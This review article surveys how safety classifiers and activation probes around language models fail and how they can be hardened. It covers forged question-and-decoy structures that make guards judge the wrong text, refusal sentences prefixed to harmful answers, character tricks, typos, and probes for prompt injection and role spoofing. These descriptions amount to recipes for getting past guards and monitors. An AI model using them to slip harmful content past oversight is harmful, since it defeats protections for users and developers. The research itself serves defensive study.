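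### What cleaning the text can undo

Software can remove invisible characters and apply Unicode normalisation before a safety classifier processes a text. Normalisation converts different ways of storing a character into one standard form. The most thorough common version, NFKC, turns a Gothic-style "T" into a plain one. It doesn't change a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a" it resembles, because they are different letters. *Stringalign* (2026) notes that Unicode publishes separate lists of such look-alikes.

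*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) combined all three steps to protect classifiers that detect AI-written text. Cleaning exactly restored 97 percent of the documents that contained zero-width characters. One detector had misclassified 98.5 percent of human-written texts with these characters as AI-written, and cleaning reduced this to 1.0 percent. Replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones returned detection to 86 to 104 percent of its original level.

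*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) found that cleaning text helps when a detector is in use, but that cleaning the detector's training data removes altered examples it could have learned from. The protected model should also receive the cleaned text, because otherwise a message in tag characters is removed from the guard's input but still reaches the model. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with the cleaned version and raising an alert if cleaning removed control characters.

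Cleaning can damage legitimate text. Graves warns that removing every zero-width character breaks some Indic scripts and emoji made of several joined characters. Replacing every Cyrillic letter that looks Latin would corrupt Russian text. *Institutional Books* uses NFKC normalization only for internal comparisons because it loses information.

Normalisation also doesn't correct "aannouncement", which contains only ordinary letters. *Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, goes further by rejoining spaced-out words, collapsing repeated letters and changing digits back into letters. It doesn't restore missing accents because the software can't always identify which ones the writer omitted, and the classifier already works well without them.

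### A forged second task

An attacker can also leave the harmful request unchanged and add other text for the guard to judge. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, studied this mainly in Shieldstral, Mistral's 3-billion-parameter guard model. Its prompt has three labelled fields: an instruction on how strict to be, a yes-or-no question about safety, and the document to judge. The labels are plain text, so an attacker can put fake ones in the document.

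The attacker adds a second question and a second, harmless document after the harmful request. Shieldstral then seems to answer the second question about the second document, and the application passes the whole text to the model. Kanwat calls this attack target rebinding and the harmless document a decoy. Like role spoofing, target rebinding forges structure with ordinary text, but it changes which text the guard judges rather than who seems to have written it.

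To find out which part of the addition matters, he took 75 harmful requests that Shieldstral flagged and added different pieces to each:

| Text added after the request | Requests classified as safe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Harmless filler of similar length | 0% |
| A sentence telling the guard to disregard the text above | 0% |
| A forged instruction and question | 0% |
| A forged document | 9% |
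| A forged question and document | 100% |
| A forged instruction, question and document | 92% |

The attack worked reliably only with a complete pair of question and document. The instruction alone failed every time, so the guard was not simply following it.

If Shieldstral judges the decoy, a harmful decoy should stop the attack. In a follow-up with 39 requests, all of them passed with a harmless decoy and none passed with a clearly harmful one. In a larger test with 150 requests and 40 decoys, Shieldstral also scored each decoy by itself for harmfulness. With decoys that scored below 0.1, 98 percent of the requests passed, and with those above 0.9, none did.

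The harmfulness of the original request evidently still affects the guard's verdict, however. A decoy with a score of 0.03 let only a third of the 39 requests through, and the median score for the combined text was 0.71.

### Do all guards judge the decoy?

Kanwat then built GuardRebind, a benchmark that tests five guards with 52 kinds of forged structure. The table counts only requests that each guard flagged without an attack, except in the first column of results. The best attack is the most successful kind for that guard, which he identified afterwards. The last column gives the most successful of four forgeries with a harmful decoy:

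| Guard | Harmful texts missed without an attack | Best attack | Imitation of the guard's own format | Harmful decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 99.2% | 71.7% | 13.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 100% | 100% | 11.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 100% | 73.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 93.4% | 81.7% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 100% | 71.7% | 9.4% |

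He cautions that target rebinding doesn't explain all these results. ShieldGemma let through about as many requests with a harmful decoy as with a harmless one (84.3 and 83.3 percent for the same forgery), so it was probably not judging the decoy. The added text seems to have disrupted its judgement more generally. Llama Guard 3 let through 41.2 percent of the requests when harmless text with no forged structure followed them, compared with 4.3 percent for Shieldstral. Part of Llama Guard 3's weakness is therefore that it tends to give too much weight to the end of the text.

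Qwen3Guard required a longer forgery. In a test on 40 requests, an imitation conversation got 5 through, but an imitation of the entire task, including its policy and list of categories, got all 40 through. The attack also worked on gpt-oss-safeguard, even though the developer's policy is in the system message, separate from the text the model classifies.

Kanwat used activation patching to look for the mechanism in Shieldstral. He compared each attacked text with a version with the request and decoy swapped. Copying activations at the forged labels changed at most 3 percent of verdicts. Copying the activation at the final position from layer 20 onward changed at least 99 percent, but that shows only where the guard produces its verdict. He did not patch the positions of the request or decoy, so the heads or neurons that select the text to judge are unknown.

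The benchmark doesn't show how often the protected model would then comply with the request.

### Training the guard to judge everything

Kanwat's remedy trains the guard to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. If *c* is the whole text, *r* the original request and *d* the decoy, the target score is

max(*f*(*c*), *f*(*r*), *f*(*d*))

where *f* is the score from the original, unmodified guard. Suppose the attack lowers *f*(*c*) to 0.02, but the request alone scores 0.99 and the decoy 0.00. The target is then 0.99. The score for the whole text is also part of the formula because two passages may be harmful only in combination.

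Training the guard requires the start and end positions of each part, but running it does not. In tests on new kinds of forged structure, with new questions and decoys, the attack's success rate fell from 75.0 percent to between 0.8 and 1.6 percent across two training runs. The guard detected ordinary harmful texts about as well as before, although the test was too small to rule out a modest loss.

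Using the simpler target of the original text's score alone taught the guard to ignore anything in a forged document. It flagged only 0.8 percent of combinations in which a harmless text came before a harmful forged document. With the maximum as its target, the guard flagged all of them.

The protection is weak against an attacker who can see the guard's scores and retry. With up to 300 attempts per request, an automated search got 47 of 50 requests past the trained guard. Most of the successful texts put the forged structure before the request, an arrangement used in less than 2 percent of the training attacks. For 26 of the 47 requests, the search also succeeded with harmless text that had no forged structure. Training on more arrangements might stop some of these attacks, but irrelevant text could still influence the guard.

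The remedy increased false alarms more in another guard, Llama Guard 3. It reduced the attack's success rate from 82.0 to 2.5 percent, but the guard then flagged 22.5 percent of harmless texts with a harmless forged pair, up from 2.4 percent.

### Sentences that sound like a refusal

A single ordinary sentence can mislead some guards, even without misspellings or imitation of their format. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines guards that judge a model's answers. WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train such guards, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled harmless. In another dataset, GR-Train, only 0.6 percent of refusals are labeled harmful. A guard trained on these examples can learn to treat any answer containing a refusal as safe, whatever else the answer contains.

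To test this, the researchers added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of 282 harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. They tried three refusals and, for comparison, three other sentences, including one about the capital of France. The table gives the share of answers for which at least one sentence changed the verdict from harmful to harmless:

| Guard | Training data | Refusal added | Other sentence added |
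|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had originally detected only 67.4 percent of these answers, so it lost more than half of its correct detections. The effect also grew as the refusal became more complete. "I cannot" changed 4.6 percent of WildGuard's verdicts and the full sentence changed 21.4 percent, while "fulfill your request" changed none.

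Aegis2 contains more varied safe answers, including some that explain a danger or offer a safer alternative. This may be why guards trained on it are less vulnerable, but the guards also differ in other ways. Retraining the same guard separately on each kind of data would be a stronger test.

Feng and colleagues then searched for the attention heads and MLP neurons responsible in seven guards. They froze each guard's weights and trained a mask to divide its components into two groups, one that kept the guard's normal behaviour and one that reproduced the mistake. Switching off the second group, which made up 0.7 to 8.6 percent of the components, reduced the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. The researchers trained the mask only on refusals at the start of an answer, but it also worked on refusals in the middle or at the end, and on another dataset.

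This is the best evidence linking any of these guard failures to particular internal components. It doesn't explain what each component does, and some of the improvement may come from the guard labeling more answers harmful in general. Llama Guard 3 1B detected 77.3 percent of harmful answers that had no added refusal, up from 64.2 percent. Its F1 score, which also reflects false alarms, fell slightly, so it must have flagged more harmless answers too.

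### Tokenization, prompt format or training data?

TokenBreak against WordPiece classifiers is the clearest case of a failure caused by tokenization, because changing only how the text was split into tokens restored many of the lost detections. Training also affects how much altered text weakens a classifier. Two Protect AI guards have the same base model and Unigram tokenizer, but the twelve character changes that Hackett and colleagues tested raised the older guard's average miss rate on injection prompts from 61.7 to 77.3 percent and the newer one's from 15.9 to 20.3 percent. If the altered prompts include those the guards already missed, as the study's definition of success implies, the older guard lost about 41 percent of its detections and the newer one about 5 percent.

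Hidden messages use characters that are stored in the text but not displayed. These characters are present before tokenization, so a safety classifier that read bytes would receive them too. Tokenization affects how easily a model can interpret them, but changing the tokenizer wouldn't make them visible to a human reviewer.

Target rebinding comes from both the prompt format and how the guard learned to read it. Kanwat tested this by enclosing the document in two reserved tokens that no text can produce. Without further training of the guard, the attack succeeded 76.8 percent of the time, about as often as before. The tokens helped only when the guard was also trained to use them, and the repeated search then succeeded on 34 of 50 requests, down from 47.

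The refusal-cue shortcut most likely comes from training data. The added sentence leaves the harmful words and their tokens intact, so neither a different tokenizer nor text cleaning would remove the false association. The results for the Aegis2 guards suggest that more varied training examples might remove it.

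## Do these weaknesses undermine monitors that read a model's internals?

A developer can monitor a model with a probe trained on its activations, instead of using the guards described so far, which check text. A probe adds little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway, whereas checking every message with a second, equally capable model could double the computation. A probe also works on the same tokens as the model it protects, so an attacker can't exploit a difference between two tokenizers. But an input that distorts the model's activations may also distort the probe's output.

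### Reading text or reading activations

In the toy vocabulary, the normal encoding of "hugs" is 9, 5. Suppose a customer who can submit token numbers sends 2, 7, 5 instead, for "h", "ug" and "s". A text monitor that decodes these numbers gets "hugs" and encodes it again with its own tokenizer, so it reaches the same verdict as it would for the normal encoding. Llama Guard missed more requests after re-splitting because Geh and colleagues gave it the unusual token numbers directly.

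Re-encoding protects the text monitor but discards the original token split, so the monitor can't detect that the model received an unusual input or measure how well the model processed it. A probe reads the activations that tokens 2, 7, 5 produced. If the model rebuilds the word well, these activations should be close to normal by the later layers, and the probe's score should hardly change. If the model rebuilds it badly, the score could rise or fall, and a developer who trained the probe only on normal splits can't know which.

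For a linear probe, geometry limits the change. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that small typing errors rotate an activation vector but barely alter its length. Rotating a vector of length *R* by an angle θ moves its tip by

2*R* sin(θ/2)

and the probe's score, before conversion to a probability, can change by at most this distance times the length of the probe's weight vector. A rotation of 10 degrees moves the tip by 0.17*R* and one of 30 degrees by 0.52*R*, so the second can affect the score three times as much.

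The probe has a different advantage against forged control tokens. Token 11 and the typed string [USER] look the same once decoded, so a text monitor can't distinguish them. Their activations differ, and a probe could in principle use that difference. But a text monitor can protect any model, even if its activations are inaccessible, while a developer must train a new probe for each model.

### Ordinary typos

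The closest evidence on how unusual tokens affect probes comes from typing errors. David and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of "Crance", and it correctly answered Paris. Yet the typo rotated the activation at the end of the message by 44 degrees, which is more than the average difference of about 35 degrees between the activations for two unrelated prompts.

One probe was trained on messages from 29 public datasets to recognise malicious requests from the last token of the user's message. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless messages, it detected 97.4 percent of malicious ones. After an average of 3.3 character changes per message, it detected 85.4 percent.

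AUROC, a common summary measure, barely reflects this loss. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The typos lowered it only from 0.998 to 0.993. But a monitor that checks millions of messages needs a strict threshold, and the typos pushed the scores of many malicious messages just below it.

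Probes that combine several positions coped better with a few typos near the end of a message, but not always with typos in every second word. The table gives the loss of detections in percentage points, at the same false-positive rate of 1 percent:

| What the probe reads | A few typos near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
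| All tokens, equal weights | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, learned attention weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, highest values | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A more complex classifier at the last token lost 12.5 points, so the problem is the probe's position rather than its simplicity.

The effect of a typo fades to less than 15 percent of its original size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues used this to repair the single-position probe. They added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the probe at the end of that text, and removed the text before the model answered. The loss fell from 12.0 to 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 points when they instead trained the probe on messages with typos. Processing the extra text took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request.

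Small typing errors therefore seem manageable, at least in the one model whose probes were tested. Heavy noise is more worrying, because typos in every second word also led models to comply with some harmful requests they had refused before. The same input could weaken both the model's refusal and the monitor.

These results don't show how a probe would respond to re-splitting alone. Some typos replace one token with another, while others change how the whole word splits, and the researchers did not measure the two effects on the probes separately.

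### Harmful meaning or familiar wording?

Unfamiliar data reduced accuracy more than typos did. When David and colleagues tested their probes on typo-free text from datasets they had left out of training, accuracy fell from above 99 percent to between 77 and 81 percent. A probe may have learned patterns specific to its training datasets instead of a general concept of harm.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined what such probes learn. They trained each probe on a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary instructions or questions. The probes were above 98 percent accurate on new examples from the same sets, but at most 44 percent accurate on harmful requests from other collections. One probe for Gemma 3 27B detected none of the requests in HarmBench.

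A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original sets, usually with more than 95 percent accuracy. This shows that the sets are easy to tell apart by wording, but not that the probes rely on wording.

To test that, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of the harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests, the probes mostly classified them correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B and requests based on AdvBench, accuracy was 99.5 percent on the original test, 20.6 percent after the replacement and 96.0 percent after the rephrasing.

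Individual words also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process.

This is strong evidence against these particular probes, but it doesn't prove that the activations lack information about harm. The probes could fit their training data without distinguishing a harmful question from a harmless one with the same structure. Feng and colleagues found a similar shortcut in text guards, which had learned to treat a refusal phrase as a sign of safety. Training on pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are harmful would show whether a probe can learn the distinction.

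Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop in performance on new data, either. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite earlier work by Fomin in which the AUROC of malicious-prompt classifiers fell by 8 to 16 points on datasets absent from training. Features that identified a particular dataset turned out not to cause that drop.

David and Fomin also tested what text to add before reading a probe. One addition told the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another used the meaningless labels A and B. They trained probes for three models on 13 collections, always testing on one they had left out. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, compared with no added text:

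| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

In Llama and Gemma, most of the gain came from asking the model to classify. Meaningful labels added little, though they helped the probes detect more attacks at a strict threshold.

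This sensitivity to format isn't the kind of shortcut Wang and colleagues found. Every message received the same addition, so it couldn't reveal which ones were malicious. The addition seems to make the activations easier to separate across datasets. But David and Fomin explicitly do not claim that their probe measures harmfulness, and a better score on new datasets doesn't show what it measures.

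### Detecting an attack or its success

A prompt injection detector can also score well on a test by recognising the prompt's layout, for example if only the attacks contain an "External content" field. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* removed this cue by putting 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts into the same template, with the same system message and labels for the user's task and the external content.

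The study compared five detectors on two open models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. PIShield is a linear probe at the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. J-Lens translates activations into vocabulary entries and looks for concepts such as "fake" and "injection". The exposure probe, by Dong and colleagues, estimates whether an agent has just read an injection. A role probe measures how much the external content resembles a system message to the model. Attention Tracker uses attention weights from selected heads to calculate

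1 − *A*<sub>task</sub> / (*A*<sub>task</sub> + *A*<sub>content</sub>)

where *A*<sub>task</sub> is the attention from the last position to the user's task and *A*<sub>content</sub> is its attention to the external content. If a head gives 3 percent of its attention to the task and 7 percent to the content, the score is 0.7. The other 90 percent, which may go to an attention sink, does not count.

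The table gives the AUROC for attacks that the model followed and attacks that it didn't, each compared with the same harmless texts:

| Detector | Qwen: followed | Qwen: not followed | Gemma: followed | Gemma: not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
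| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield and J-Lens were worse at detecting attacks that succeeded than attacks that failed, by 0.10 to 0.27, while the other three were better by 0.05 to 0.26. A crude injection may be easy for a model to recognise and therefore to reject, which would explain why PIShield did best on attacks that failed. Attention Tracker instead measures whether the model is drawing on the attacker's text as it begins to answer.

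The overall AUROC can therefore rank the wrong detector first. On Gemma, PIShield had the highest overall score, 0.935, but Attention Tracker and the exposure probe were better at detecting the attacks that worked. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also describes a study called BASIS, in which a probe for detecting injections reached an AUROC of 1.000 on that task but only 0.707 at predicting whether an attack would succeed. A probe trained on whether attacks succeeded reached 0.953.

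The difference between successful and failed attacks may partly reflect wording, because the researchers added text to some failed attacks to make them succeed. Attacks altered this way made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. On Qwen, they made up only 53 of 800, and every detector's difference went in the same direction, so the added text can't be the whole explanation.

The study also didn't test the detectors with harmless texts in a different template, so it shows how well they work without that difference as a cue, but not how much the cue would have inflated their scores. A separate study it cites suggests the effect can be large, because the length, position or visual appearance of the injected material could explain that study's AUROC of 0.998.

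### Dictionary features and their labels

A developer could monitor named features instead of training a probe for each danger. Developers usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a form of dictionary learning. If one feature seems to represent weapons, for example, the monitor can raise an alert whenever that feature activates.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how stable these features are when one token of the input changes. They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with published dictionaries. For each text, an automated search looked for a token that would make the active features resemble those of an unrelated text, or switch a chosen feature on or off. They measured resemblance by

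|*I*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *I*<sub>2</sub>| / *k*

where *I*<sub>1</sub> and *I*<sub>2</sub> are the sets of the *k* most active features for the two texts. If *k* is 100 and the texts share 20 features, the overlap is 0.2. In one published example, a single replacement doubled the overlap.

The search succeeded in most scenarios, while the model's own activations changed little. This may be partly because a dictionary keeps only the strongest features, so a slight change in the activations can replace one feature with another. A monitor could then report a different concept even though the model's state is nearly the same.

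The study treats a change of one token as a small change in meaning, which is doubtful for texts of 5 to 30 tokens, where a single word can reverse the meaning. The model's activations moved only slightly, which is better evidence that the dictionary is at fault. The search also used gradients from the model and the dictionary, which an outside attacker would not normally have, so we can learn little about accidental changes from its success rate.

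Even a stable feature can mislead if its label is wrong. Language models usually write these labels from examples of text that activate the feature. In work on line breaks, Sinii and Balagansky compared such labels with measured activity. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was most active about 62 characters after the last line break, and one in Gemma 2 9B about 69 characters after it. The automatic labels for features like these often sounded plausible but left out that the features track position.

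This may happen because a labeller looks for words the examples share, and a position in a line need not involve any particular word. Choosing a monitor's features by label alone could therefore include one that responds to formatting. Plotting a feature's activity against simple properties such as length and position would catch some of these errors.

### Role probes as detectors

The software that builds a prompt records who sent each message, so a monitor for role confusion can compare a probe's output with the correct role. If the probe indicates that the model is treating part of a tool result as the user's words, something is wrong. Edelman and colleagues used role probes to build a detector this way.

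The probes were trained on artificial conversations with real control tokens and random tokens as messages. Random text has no style, so a probe has to learn how the model represents the role that the control tokens assign. It reads the activations from all layers and scores each token. The detector decides whether to flag a tool result by its highest token score, so an attacker can't dilute the signal with harmless text.

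For both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, the probes could detect more than 99 percent of spoofed messages with no false positives on 2,156 harmless conversations from three sources. With a sample of that size, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.14 percent, or 1,400 false alarms in a million conversations. At a threshold set to allow 0.1 percent false positives, the probes also flagged none of another 1,000 clean conversations.

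The main baselines were three other kinds of linear probe. One followed the method of Ye and colleagues, which uses single passages of web text instead of conversations. Edelman and colleagues trained more than 100 versions of it for each model, but even the best did worse. The other two were trained directly on clean and injected tool results, and they also did worse, especially when their training examples contained no imitation markers.

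The comparison with the last two is not quite even, because they were trained on 800 conversations and each role probe on 86,650. Still, random conversations take almost no effort to produce, whereas realistic attacks take work to collect and soon become outdated.

The researchers also tried asking the model who had sent a passage, which detected every injection at first. When the injected text told the model how to answer such questions, this method detected none of the attacks on Gemma and 25 percent of those on Qwen. The role probes still detected them all.

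These results seem to conflict with *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, where the role probe's overall AUROC was only 0.707 on Qwen and 0.770 on Gemma. But that probe was trained on single documents, and many of the attacks it was tested on did not imitate another speaker. Edelman and colleagues tested only role spoofing, and only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. Their detector would miss an injection that persuades a model while remaining recognisably part of a web page.

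Tool results that legitimately contain conversations, such as customer support transcripts, would be a harder test for false positives. The researchers did not report attacks optimised against the probe.

### A warning that the model misread a word

Another internal signal could indicate that the model has misread its input, whether or not the input is harmful. Busigin and Pinter built a probe that predicts from early activations whether a model will succeed in rebuilding a split word. They ranked split words by canonicity, the similarity between the rebuilt word and its single-token form late in the network. They then took the top and bottom fifths and calculated the direction

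**d** = (**μ**<sub>success</sub> − **μ**<sub>failure</sub>) / |**μ**<sub>success</sub> − **μ**<sub>failure</sub>|

where the two **μ** vectors are the average activations of each group at the last fragment. The probe's score for a new word is the dot product of its activation with **d**.

At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction learned from isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context. With randomly shuffled labels, the probe for Llama 2 performed at chance.

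These scores exclude the middle 60 percent of words, which would be the hardest to classify, so performance on all words would probably be lower. False alarms are also more likely in long messages. If a threshold wrongly flagged 1 percent of correctly rebuilt words, a message with 200 such words would have an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A practical monitor would need to look for an unusual number of failures, or for failures in words that matter to the request.

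Busigin and Pinter suggest using the signal to flag tokenization failures before the model finishes its answer. None of the studies described here, including theirs, tested it on jailbreaks or as an aid to another monitor. A developer might be able to use it to detect when a harmfulness probe is working from badly rebuilt words, so that the software could re-encode the text or consult a text monitor.

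The probe would miss an attack in which the model rebuilds the words well enough to comply. When a customer submits token numbers directly, decoding and re-encoding them is a simpler and exact check. The probe would be more useful for misspelled and rare words, which even the canonical tokenization breaks into fragments. But these words often have no single-token form, so Busigin and Pinter's method can't be used to check whether the model rebuilt them correctly.

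### Probes in a commercial product

At least one major developer, Anthropic, already uses probes against prompt injection. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes probes that screen each tool's output for anything resembling an injected instruction before the model uses that output. Edelman and colleagues call these linear probes.

Anthropic tested the probes with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking on, 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without the probes and 0.18 percent with them. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 13 to 4. For the older Opus 4.8 without extended thinking, the probes reduced the success rate from 17.44 to 4.11 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 26 of the 40 scenarios.

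The benefit was inconsistent. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, and the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its graphical interface, the probes lowered the rate from 0.54 to 0.25 percent with extended thinking but made no measurable difference without it.

In a browser test with 129 scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded when Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, 3.70 percent of attempts succeeded with extended thinking on. The test doesn't separate the effect of the probes from that of the classifier.

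Probes can therefore reduce successful attacks in realistic settings, even if researchers can't say exactly what the probes have learned. The attack rates don't measure how often the probes flag harmless tool results, which would determine how strictly a developer could set the probes.

### What researchers have not measured

None of these studies tested a harmfulness probe on the re-split requests that Geh and colleagues used to get past refusal. Such a test should record, for each request, whether the model complied, whether the probe flagged it and whether a text monitor flagged the re-encoded text. The important cases are those where the model understood the request and complied but the probe's score fell below its threshold.

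Glitch tokens and long repetitions also need testing. Repeated tokens can develop the massive activations of an attention sink. These activations could dominate the output of a probe that averages over all positions or selects the highest values, but nobody has reported whether they do.

The largest gap in the evidence is how many attacks would get past a text monitor and a probe used together, because the studies measure each kind of monitor separately. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss 1 percent if their errors were independent, but 10 percent if they missed the same attacks. It is also unknown how much the miss rate would rise against an attacker who could see both verdicts and try again.
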